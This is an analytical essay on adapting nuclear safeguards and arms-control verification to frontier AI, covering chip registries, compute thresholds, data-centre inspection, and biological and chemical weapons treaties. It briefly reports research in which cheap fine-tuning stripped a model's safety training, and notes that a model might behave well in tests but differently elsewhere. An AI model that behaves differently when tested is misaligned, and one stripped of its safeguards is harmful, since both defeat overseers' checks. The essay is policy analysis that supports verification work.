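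Even a false declaration can be useful, because it gives inspectors details to check that silence would not. Syria bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged to have very likely been a secret reactor.

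In material accounting, inspectors compare how much nuclear material a plant should have with how much they measure. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. The two figures rarely match exactly, because every measurement has some error, so the IAEA has to decide how large a gap matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Critics think these figures are too high and that a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much.

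Inspectors usually come monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They count items, tip cans to feel their weight, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. A state could remove a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors check many containers quickly and measure a random sample precisely. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

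Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting everything at each visit. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody opened it, the previous count still holds. When the figures don't match, the IAEA asks for an explanation, measures again or requests access to more places. It can report a state to the Security Council if the state hasn't let it verify that nobody diverted material, even without proof that anyone did.

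### What the inspectors missed

Baker found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the NPT's standard safeguards. States that wanted a bomb, such as Iraq, built secret plants instead, which the standard safeguards weren't designed to find. The negotiators who designed them expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and doubted that most states could build everything they would need. They also thought governments would refuse to give inspectors wider access.

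After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and they can ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for particles left behind after nuclear material was moved. Such samples revealed man-made uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran.

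The protocol made secret plants harder to hide, but many states have never accepted it. In its statement for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted it, and couldn't yet conclude that those 60 had no undeclared nuclear activities. The agency also depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services. Baker couldn't find a state where it had begun to investigate a secret plant mainly because of its own routine work. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same help, and the intelligence services best able to provide it belong to the countries with the most advanced AI.

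### Is there anything to measure?

OpenAI's call for an agency like the IAEA met objections within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree on the threat. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises another objection, that AI is hard to safeguard like nuclear material because it is intangible.

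In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) made this second objection in more detail. Nuclear weapons require special materials with signatures that instruments can measure, even in trace amounts. AI is mostly software, and people use it for almost everything. Afina and Lewis concluded that the IAEA's methods wouldn't work for AI. They preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, along with an international body modelled on the climate panel. AI Frontiers later published a related complaint that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

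Belfield answered this objection by arguing that training takes huge and visible equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that engineers can count the operations chips perform, which gives inspectors a quantity to check.

This is a good reply about training, which Afina and Lewis themselves accepted can take heavy investment and enormous processing power. Their objection is stronger after training, because running a finished model takes far less equipment than creating it.

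Chips also leave less evidence than uranium, which leaves particles behind in a building after it is removed. Ansari treats monitoring of electricity use as the counterpart of environmental sampling, but it is a weak one. Inspectors can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling by power use alone, whereas man-made uranium at an undeclared site has few innocent explanations.

Chip inspections can't detect copied model weights, which is a bigger gap. If somebody removes plutonium from a store, the next count will be short, but copying a file of weights leaves the original and every chip in place. A chip count can show who is able to train a frontier model, but not how many copies of the model exist or who has them.

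### Counting chips

Baker sketches a system for keeping track of chips to show that it is feasible, but does not recommend it. Every advanced chip would have its own identifier, and its owner would report its location. Owners could keep the fastest chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and recycling plants, or in transit between them. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask the operator to produce those chips and look for signs of tampering. Monitors could watch the exits of chip factories, as American inspectors once did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk.

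| Safeguards step | Nuclear material | AI chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Sites, amounts and floor plans | Data centres, chip factories, and the number and type of chips |
| Accounting | Opening stock, plus receipts, minus shipments | A registry that follows each chip from factory to recycling |
| Significant quantity | Roughly enough for one bomb | Enough chips to train a restricted model in a set time |
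| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone opened a container | Show whether anyone moved or altered a chip |
| Inspection | Counting, weighing and measuring radiation | Checking the identity and condition of a random sample |
| Environmental sampling | Particles on surfaces | No close equivalent; power use, heat and satellite images can help |
| Additional Protocol | Access to related and undeclared sites | Access to suspected data centres and makers of chip equipment |

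Random sampling makes the task manageable. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of about 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. In general, inspectors need to examine about log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*) chips, where *N* is the number on the list, *M* is the number missing and *p* is the chance of catching at least one. Baker assumes that there are 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed at the time, and that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year and checks another 25,000 seals.

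Inspections also interrupt work. Baker estimates that nuclear inspections cost the world about 0.002% of its economic output in lost production, and that chip inspections might cost 0.006% even if AI chips produced all of that output. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough. Baker also assumes that an inspector can tell fairly quickly whether a chip is in order, which engineers still have to make possible.

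A chip's location is easier to check. A trusted server can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions, and rates an inventory of data-centre hardware as having low feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and other open sources about AI much higher, because independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Ansari thinks governments could set up a chip registry in the near term and inspect buildings now. That rating is about engineering, so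 it is compatible with Krawec's. Together, the two judgements suggest that politics is holding back the counting of chips more than technology is.

### What did the chips compute?

A country could account for every chip and still break a treaty, because a declared data centre can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to this problem. Inspectors would have to establish that developers did the work they declared and that this work followed the rules. They would also have to rule out large undeclared jobs on the declared chips, and large groups of undeclared chips. A cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so doing one very well can't make up for doing another poorly.

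Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think any one of them, if complete, could be sufficient on its own. One layer relies on security features inside the chips that would allow them to run only approved software and keep a signed record of what they did. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced such features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some in a trial with Anthropic. But manufacturers designed them largely to protect cloud customers from one another, and a government may not trust chips from a rival.

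Two more layers use equipment outside the chips. A network tap would intercept the data that chips exchange, so a checker could look for anything inconsistent with the declared work. Alternatively, sensors could measure power use or something similar to estimate a data centre's total computing. A trusted computer would then repeat parts of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the checker can start from one copy, process the same data and see whether the result matches the next copy. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for the whole total, little computing could have gone to a secret project.

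The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They need the least new technology, and a large training project involves many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues treat these layers as largely independent. That seems too optimistic for a police state, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can probably tell its engineers what to say in interviews.

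Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or has never faced a determined attacker. Engineers still need to design secure chips, taps and sensors, and work out how to compare the data from these devices with what a developer has declared. Until they make substantial progress, a capable state could probably defeat the layers that depend on chips or devices.

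In their 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules about computing in data centres today, but that inspectors could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret government work. They are much less optimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years.

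One proposed scheme needs special-purpose devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both countries have checked. Developers would send encrypted evidence there, and its computers would test the evidence without revealing it to anyone. This doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but somebody has to design the devices, persuade both countries that they are safe, and install them on a very large scale.

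Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Governments can already inspect buildings, monitor power and restrict exports, but they don't yet have chips that reliably count their own operations for an inspector, or cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a frontier model. Ansari expects the most important of the missing tools to take six to eight years or more, because chips with new features take up to four years to develop and about another four to become widespread enough.

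| Study | Available now | Still to build | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Nuclear methods that inspectors could adapt to chips | Affordable checks that don't expose secrets | After substantial preparation |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, sensors and ways to analyse their data | People-based layers first, the others after more research |
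| Harack and colleagues | Verification that states are pooling AI resources as agreed | Devices in data centres and a jointly checked data centre | Five years of serious effort |
| Ansari | Inspections, power monitoring, export controls | Chips that count operations, proof of training | Six to eight years or more |

The two estimates are closer than they look. Ansari's mostly reflects the time needed for new chips to replace old ones, while Harack and colleagues would put separate devices around the chips that data centres already have. Both estimates count from when serious work begins. Ansari also estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which would allow a few governments to insist on new features, could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are one researcher's judgement, but if they are about right, even a prompt start would leave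 little time to spare.

An agreement that governments wanted sooner would have to rely on counting chips, visiting data centres, talking to staff and spying. These methods might reveal a very large project that openly broke the rules, but they would give much less assurance about what a data centre was doing within the rules' limits. Timing matters because Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 of dangers six to twelve months away.

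Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show evidence of tampering, much as an IAEA seal does, but doesn't need unbreakable chips. A government with excellent laboratories might defeat the protection on a few chips, but it would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving signs for inspectors to find. The more serious danger is that somebody builds a weakness into a whole line of chips before they leave the factory. Comparing randomly sampled chips can't reveal that weakness, because they all share it.

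### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Suppose a treaty restricts training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer wants to finish one in 90 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the installation needs about 45 megawatts. An installation that size is expensive, uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide.

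Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, an equally capable model needs a ninth of the original compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same kind of chip and the same 90 days, that takes about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. After four years, it takes about 400 chips and little more than half a megawatt. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

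The yearly tripling in efficiency is an assumption, like the speed and power of the chips, but a different rate would mostly change the timing. After two years, the developer would need about 8,000 chips if efficiency doubled each year, or about 320 if it rose tenfold each year. The number of chips needed would fall below 1,000 after about five years if efficiency doubled annually, a little over three years if it tripled, and a year and a half if it rose tenfold.

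Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, although designers can reduce how much they use and critics may be right that the IAEA's "significant quantity" is too high. No similar minimum is known for AI. On the assumptions above, a treaty that defined a significant quantity of chips as 32,000 would be about nine times too lenient within two years.

The smaller number also makes random checks harder. If the world's registry contained 10 million chips and 32,000 were missing, inspectors would need to examine about 720 to have a 90% chance of noticing. If only 3,600 were missing, they would need to examine about 6,400, which is still affordable. The change is harder to compensate for outside the registry, because a 5-megawatt site attracts much less attention than a 45-megawatt one.

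Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, or sixteenfold every two years. If that growth continued from 10²⁶ FLOP, the leaders would be training models with 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP two years later. Such a run would take 720 megawatts and more than 500,000 of the chips in this example. A fixed threshold would then catch every leading model by a wide margin but miss smaller ones that could do what the leaders had done two years earlier.

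Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that the strictest rules apply only to models near the frontier. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower its threshold every year. MIRI's draft starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research on better algorithms to slow this process. If the chips in the example are comparable to the draft's H100s, and the tripling continued for seven years, about 15 would be enough, just below the number the draft would let people keep without monitoring. Nobody knows whether efficiency will improve at a constant rate for so long, but a treaty meant to last for decades has to allow for that possibility.

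Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. A model can often give better answers if it computes for longer after being asked a question, and training thresholds don't count that extra computation. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting their thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do. For now, laws that use thresholds rely on companies to report their own figures, and no government has an independent technical way to check them.

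Baker and colleagues conclude that it is probably impossible to permanently prevent people from using a given amount of compute or reaching a given capability. Inspectors could instead monitor frontier AI development, so that governments learn what new models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This is a reasonable aim for dangers that people can defend against, such as cyberattacks, but it does little to address the concern of MIRI's researchers that the first superintelligence could cause human extinction.

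### How much can a government afford to show?

An inspector needs to see enough to catch cheating, but a government will refuse to show anything that would endanger its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely reveal as much as the other needs to see. Otherwise, two countries may fail to agree on a limit that would benefit both.

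Some arms control inspections have limited what inspectors could see. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. At the Votkinsk missile factory, American inspectors checked what came out but never went inside.

It is harder to protect secrets when inspecting an AI model than when inspecting a warhead, because what an inspector most needs to examine is often what the owner most wants to protect. A rival who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, without the work of building it that would remain after seeing the shape of a warhead. Baker and colleagues hope to solve this with computers that let very little information out. The two sides would agree on a test and examine its code in advance. The developer would then supply the model in encrypted form, the inspectors would supply their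 questions, and the only result might be "pass" or "fail". If this worked, inspectors could learn whether a model met a rule without learning how the model worked. But both governments would have to trust the computer, which is why so much of the research is about hardware.

A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Unlike data centres, though, nuclear forces could be dispersed in a crisis, and Baker notes that the 1991 START treaty let each side suspend almost all of its inspections while it did this. Threats of sabotage, which some American strategists favour, would make governments even less willing to hand over such a list.

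Two studies from Uppsala University look at the inspections that states have accepted. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how much inspectors could see, how independent they were, and whether a state could refuse a visit. The three highest scores went to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia: START with 59, New START with 57 and the 1987 missile treaty with 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions.

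Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the strongest systems better than danger does. The superpowers had similar weapons, so they stood to gain and lose equally from inspecting each other. This explanation fits the top three treaties well but not the fourth, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which scored 49 although Iran was far weaker than the countries it negotiated with. Iran accepted intrusive inspections because it wanted relief from sanctions, so a good enough offer can sometimes make up for a lack of symmetry. The exact scores depend on how much weight the researchers gave each feature, and they built a tool that lets readers change the weights.

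The United States and China are more alike in AI than any other two countries, which on this view is encouraging for verification. But if a treaty also covered all other countries, Wan and colleagues find that such agreements usually have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They expect inspectors of frontier AI to get reports and limited access rather than a full view of systems and training data.

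Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use continuous monitoring to make the most of limited access. In their data, inspectors who worked for an institution used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors whom one state sent to another. An AI agency could track electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, and send inspectors only when something looked wrong. They also want a treaty to forbid members from interfering with one another's satellites and other means of observation. All ten such clauses in their data come from treaties between two states, so a clause binding more states would have no precedent there.

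Under this proposal, unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This would remove one political obstacle, but inspections would then depend heavily on the instruments' accuracy. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when a data centre's operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who didn't. Ansari found no published figure for how often electricity readings alone would raise a false alarm. If the rate is high, an automatic trigger could send inspectors to many data centres that are only running weather forecasts.

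## Does dual use defeat arms control for AI?

The same AI model can help a company test its own software and help a spy break into somebody else's, so an inspector who knew exactly what a data centre was computing might still not know whether to object. But almost every technology is dual use to some degree, and states have still limited warships, missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons. Dual use has caused treaty-makers the most trouble in biology, which resembles AI in several important ways.

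### Two ways of being dual use

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies a 2023 theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. The theory separates two properties that people often confuse. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

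If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, cheating is hard to detect, so inspectors have to see more. If the technology is also widely used, inspections are riskier for the country that allows them, because inspectors will see things unrelated to the treaty. Someone checking that a factory makes no armed drones might learn how it builds its batteries, or which part of it to bomb in a war. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where inspectors need to see more than governments can safely show them.

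| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since the 1970s | Yes | A few tasks | Limits, at first checked without inspectors |
| Warships | Yes | Ships have many uses | Limits between the world wars, without inspectors |
| Nuclear | No | A few tasks | The NPT, with inspections |
| Chemical | No | Few military uses, many civilian ones | A ban, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
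| Biological, since the 1950s | No | Many uses | A ban, without inspections |
| AI | Mostly no | Many uses, and growing | No treaty limiting frontier models |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five have spent time in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and spacecraft. Of these, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is separate from most other activity, so an inspector at a West German reactor in the 1970s would have learned little about the West German army.

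A technology can also move in or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviets launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. A few years later the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch pads. The two countries could then limit missiles without inspectors. Spacecraft moved into the dead zone. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it.

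Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone and efforts to control its military uses to fail, but they base this forecast on a small number of cases. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles for weapons. They deliberately left out technologies that only make weapons work better, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is often more like electricity than like a missile. They also don't claim that technology alone determines whether arms control succeeds, and the history of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) shows that it doesn't.

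### A ban on purposes

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment for using them as weapons. It doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

The negotiators had good reasons to ban purposes rather than particular microbes. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and doctors need samples to diagnose and treat disease. A list would also have gone out of date, whereas a ban on purposes covers organisms nobody had imagined in 1972. At a BWC meeting in August 2026, the chairman mentioned recent reports of AI designing viruses that don't exist in nature. The treaty already forbids making such a virus as a weapon.

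The disadvantage of a rule based on purpose is that inspectors can't see purpose. Measuring quantities doesn't help much either, because a few cells can grow into a large batch within days and a laboratory can destroy the batch just as quickly. The accounting that works for plutonium would therefore fail for microbes. In this respect microbes are more like model weights, which can also be copied and deleted quickly, than like uranium.

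The Soviet Union took advantage of this almost immediately. It was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet at about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some, but it was also the civilian cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to show that it wasn't.

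In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, who had done much to persuade the United States to renounce biological weapons, found this explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team there that found most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed. Other governments had suspected the Soviet Union since at least 1980, but they had no clear picture of the programme until Pasechnik defected.

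Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. Russian officials toured Pfizer's American plants, which alarmed the drug industry, while Russia kept its military laboratories closed. The visits soon stopped. They had raised both parts of the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, since visitors could learn commercial secrets at a drug factory but could not rule out a weapons programme elsewhere.

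### The inspections that never happened

In 1995 the BWC's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise. Under it, states would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another state suspected a violation. Supporters wanted to make a government considering cheating less sure of getting away with it, though they didn't expect inspectors to find every secret weapon.

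Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported the text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations kept changing. States could declare only an almost random selection of them, and inspectors could visit only a sample of that selection. Most visits would take place in countries with many such facilities and little reason to cheat. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information, but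 would have put company secrets and American defences against biological attack at risk.

The Pentagon had some evidence that a small weapons plant would be hard to spot. In 1999 and 2000, in a project called Bacchus, it built one in Nevada from equipment anybody could buy, and used it to grow harmless relatives of anthrax. The *New York Times* reported this six weeks after Mahley's speech. The project also helps explain why the United States didn't want foreign inspectors, who might have had trouble telling Bacchus from a real weapons programme.

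Mahley's argument comes close to describing the dead zone, but it doesn't prove that technology caused the protocol to fail. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the text. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the previous administration would have "embraced" it. Laboratories were no easier to inspect under Clinton than under Bush. The talks might have failed anyway, since some states wanted an end to export controls in return for their agreement. Dual use made inspections less valuable and more burdensome, but governments still had to decide whether the agreement was worth it.

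For the next two decades the treaty's members made almost no progress. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification was on the agenda again. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that diplomats should use the political opening and worry less about the details. Sceptics were unimpressed, as the title of The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* suggests. AI could help analysts search trade records or satellite images, but the dispute in 2001 was largely about what governments would let anyone see.

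The BWC working group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a diary of the August meeting in Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates also still disagreed about how freely countries should share biological materials and equipment.

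By the end of that week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the 2022 conference, still warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and a review conference follows in 2027. The draft would set up one body to advise on new science and another to help countries with peaceful biology. It also lists what future discussions of verification might cover, but even if adopted in full, it wouldn't create an inspectorate.

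CBW Events points out that biological weapons haven't spread the way many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The armed forces' lack of interest in these weapons probably helped too. A ban that nobody can check works best when few governments want the weapon, and many governments want AI.

### Why chemical inspections work better

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans chemicals by purpose, so using any poisonous chemical as a weapon violates it. But its negotiators added lists of chemicals so that inspectors would know where to look. The strictest controls apply to agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful uses. Looser controls apply to chemicals that factories need, such as phosgene, which they use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A company that handles more than a certain amount of a listed chemical must declare it and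 may have to admit inspectors.

Mahley himself explained why this approach wouldn't transfer to biology. Only a limited number of factories make the chemicals used in nerve agents, and those chemicals are so toxic and corrosive that the factories need recognisable equipment. An undeclared factory of this kind is therefore suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could do some weapons work.

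The chemical lists have gaps too. Chlorine isn't on them because it is widely used to purify water. International investigators found that Syrian government forces dropped it on towns after Syria had joined the treaty. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and states added them to the lists only after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Incomplete lists can still be useful. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

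AI has no obvious equivalent of sarin, and the closest candidates are a few abilities that some researchers want to ban outright. Hickey, for example, suggests that states might ban models that can replicate themselves. Such a ban would be valuable if developers could build models without this ability, but a model can replicate itself by copying files and renting servers, which are ordinary skills for an AI agent that manages a company's computers. Inspectors would have to test how a model used those skills, and a model that behaved well in a test might behave differently elsewhere.

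### One model with many uses

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues that AI becomes harder to classify as it becomes more capable. A narrow system that steers a car can't do much else. A general model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. Developers can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset, and this costs far less than building the model did. Converting a civilian nuclear programme to military use takes new work with nuclear material, which inspectors have a chance to detect, but a civilian model may need only new instructions.

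Some tasks are dual use even when the user's request is clear. A model finds a security flaw in a browser the same way whether the user is the browser's maker, who will repair it, or a criminal, who will exploit it. A biologist who asks how a virus escapes the immune system may be designing a vaccine or a weapon. The harmful and harmless uses differ only once somebody acts on the answer, which an inspector at the data centre cannot see.

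A company that runs a model can monitor its customers and cut some of them off. It loses that power if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that ordinary computers can run compressed versions of some of them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. So even if every leading company refused to help with some dangerous task, people might have to wait only months for a capable model they could run themselves.

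Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. In experiments that Gomes cites, researchers weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes notes that the model was closed and that the researchers used its developer's paid fine-tuning service, and concludes that restricting open weights does not address the real vulnerability. This conclusion goes too far, because a company that keeps its model closed can improve its checks, refuse a customer or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

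Gomes argues more persuasively that if rich countries restricted open-weight models, users might turn to smugglers or to suppliers outside any agreement. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud data centres with AI chips. Open-weight models let the rest use AI without sending their data abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American controls on the chips it could buy. Gomes would leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips, under an international system roughly like the IAEA's for nuclear material. Gomes acknowledges that this would leave out all the older chips already in use.

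### Can designers make the uses look different?

The history of missiles suggests that arms control can work for a dual-use technology if inspectors can tell its permitted forms from its banned ones. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Both sides could accept the result because it was a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model, but other experts don't yet accept their methods as proof.

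Hickey draws a different lesson from the same treaty. The two governments agreed that a particular class of missile was dangerous, and each was confident it could recognise the other's. Hickey therefore looks for where civilian and military AI differ most. Data and algorithms are almost useless for telling them apart, and computing power is only a little better. Weapons are much easier to identify. An AI system in a small drone has to react immediately and run on light hardware, so it will probably differ from an AI assistant in an office.

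For this reason Hickey would limit the missiles, drones and other weapons that carry AI but not the models, so countries could keep using general models throughout their economies. Hickey points out that a specialised weapon can even reassure a rival. Russia's leaders could welcome an American move to Aegis interceptors in 2009 because these were designed to stop shorter-range missiles, such as Iran's, and would have done little against Russia's own. A general system would be less reassuring, because if it learned to track one kind of missile it might learn to track the others.

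This is probably the most practical approach for military hardware, because inspectors already know how to count missiles. It works less well for military planning and weapons research, where a civilian model may already meet an army's needs. Hickey also accepts that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner could change the software after they left. Hickey suggests that countries could test one another's models, much as the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Governments would be most reluctant to share the most important results, such as how well a model could find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers.

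Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states use a technology in the dead zone, because nobody can reliably check what states own. The American and Chinese promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is such a rule. Vaynman and Volpe admit that other countries may discover a violation only after it has caused damage. Late discovery may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power station, but not for an irreversible mistake.

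### Preparing for the damage instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is the wrong aim for AI and that governments should mostly stop trying to keep it out of the wrong hands. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building any given model keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to contain it. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, a failure or theft at one of them would affect everyone, and the people who defend hospitals and power grids might not have the best tools.

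Narayanan and Kapoor respond to dual use by putting defences where harm becomes visible. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. A spam filter can detect that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers, and a browser can warn recipients about the link. They call the broader aim resilience, which means helping society withstand harm and recover from it. In biology this would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early. In computer security, defenders could use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them.

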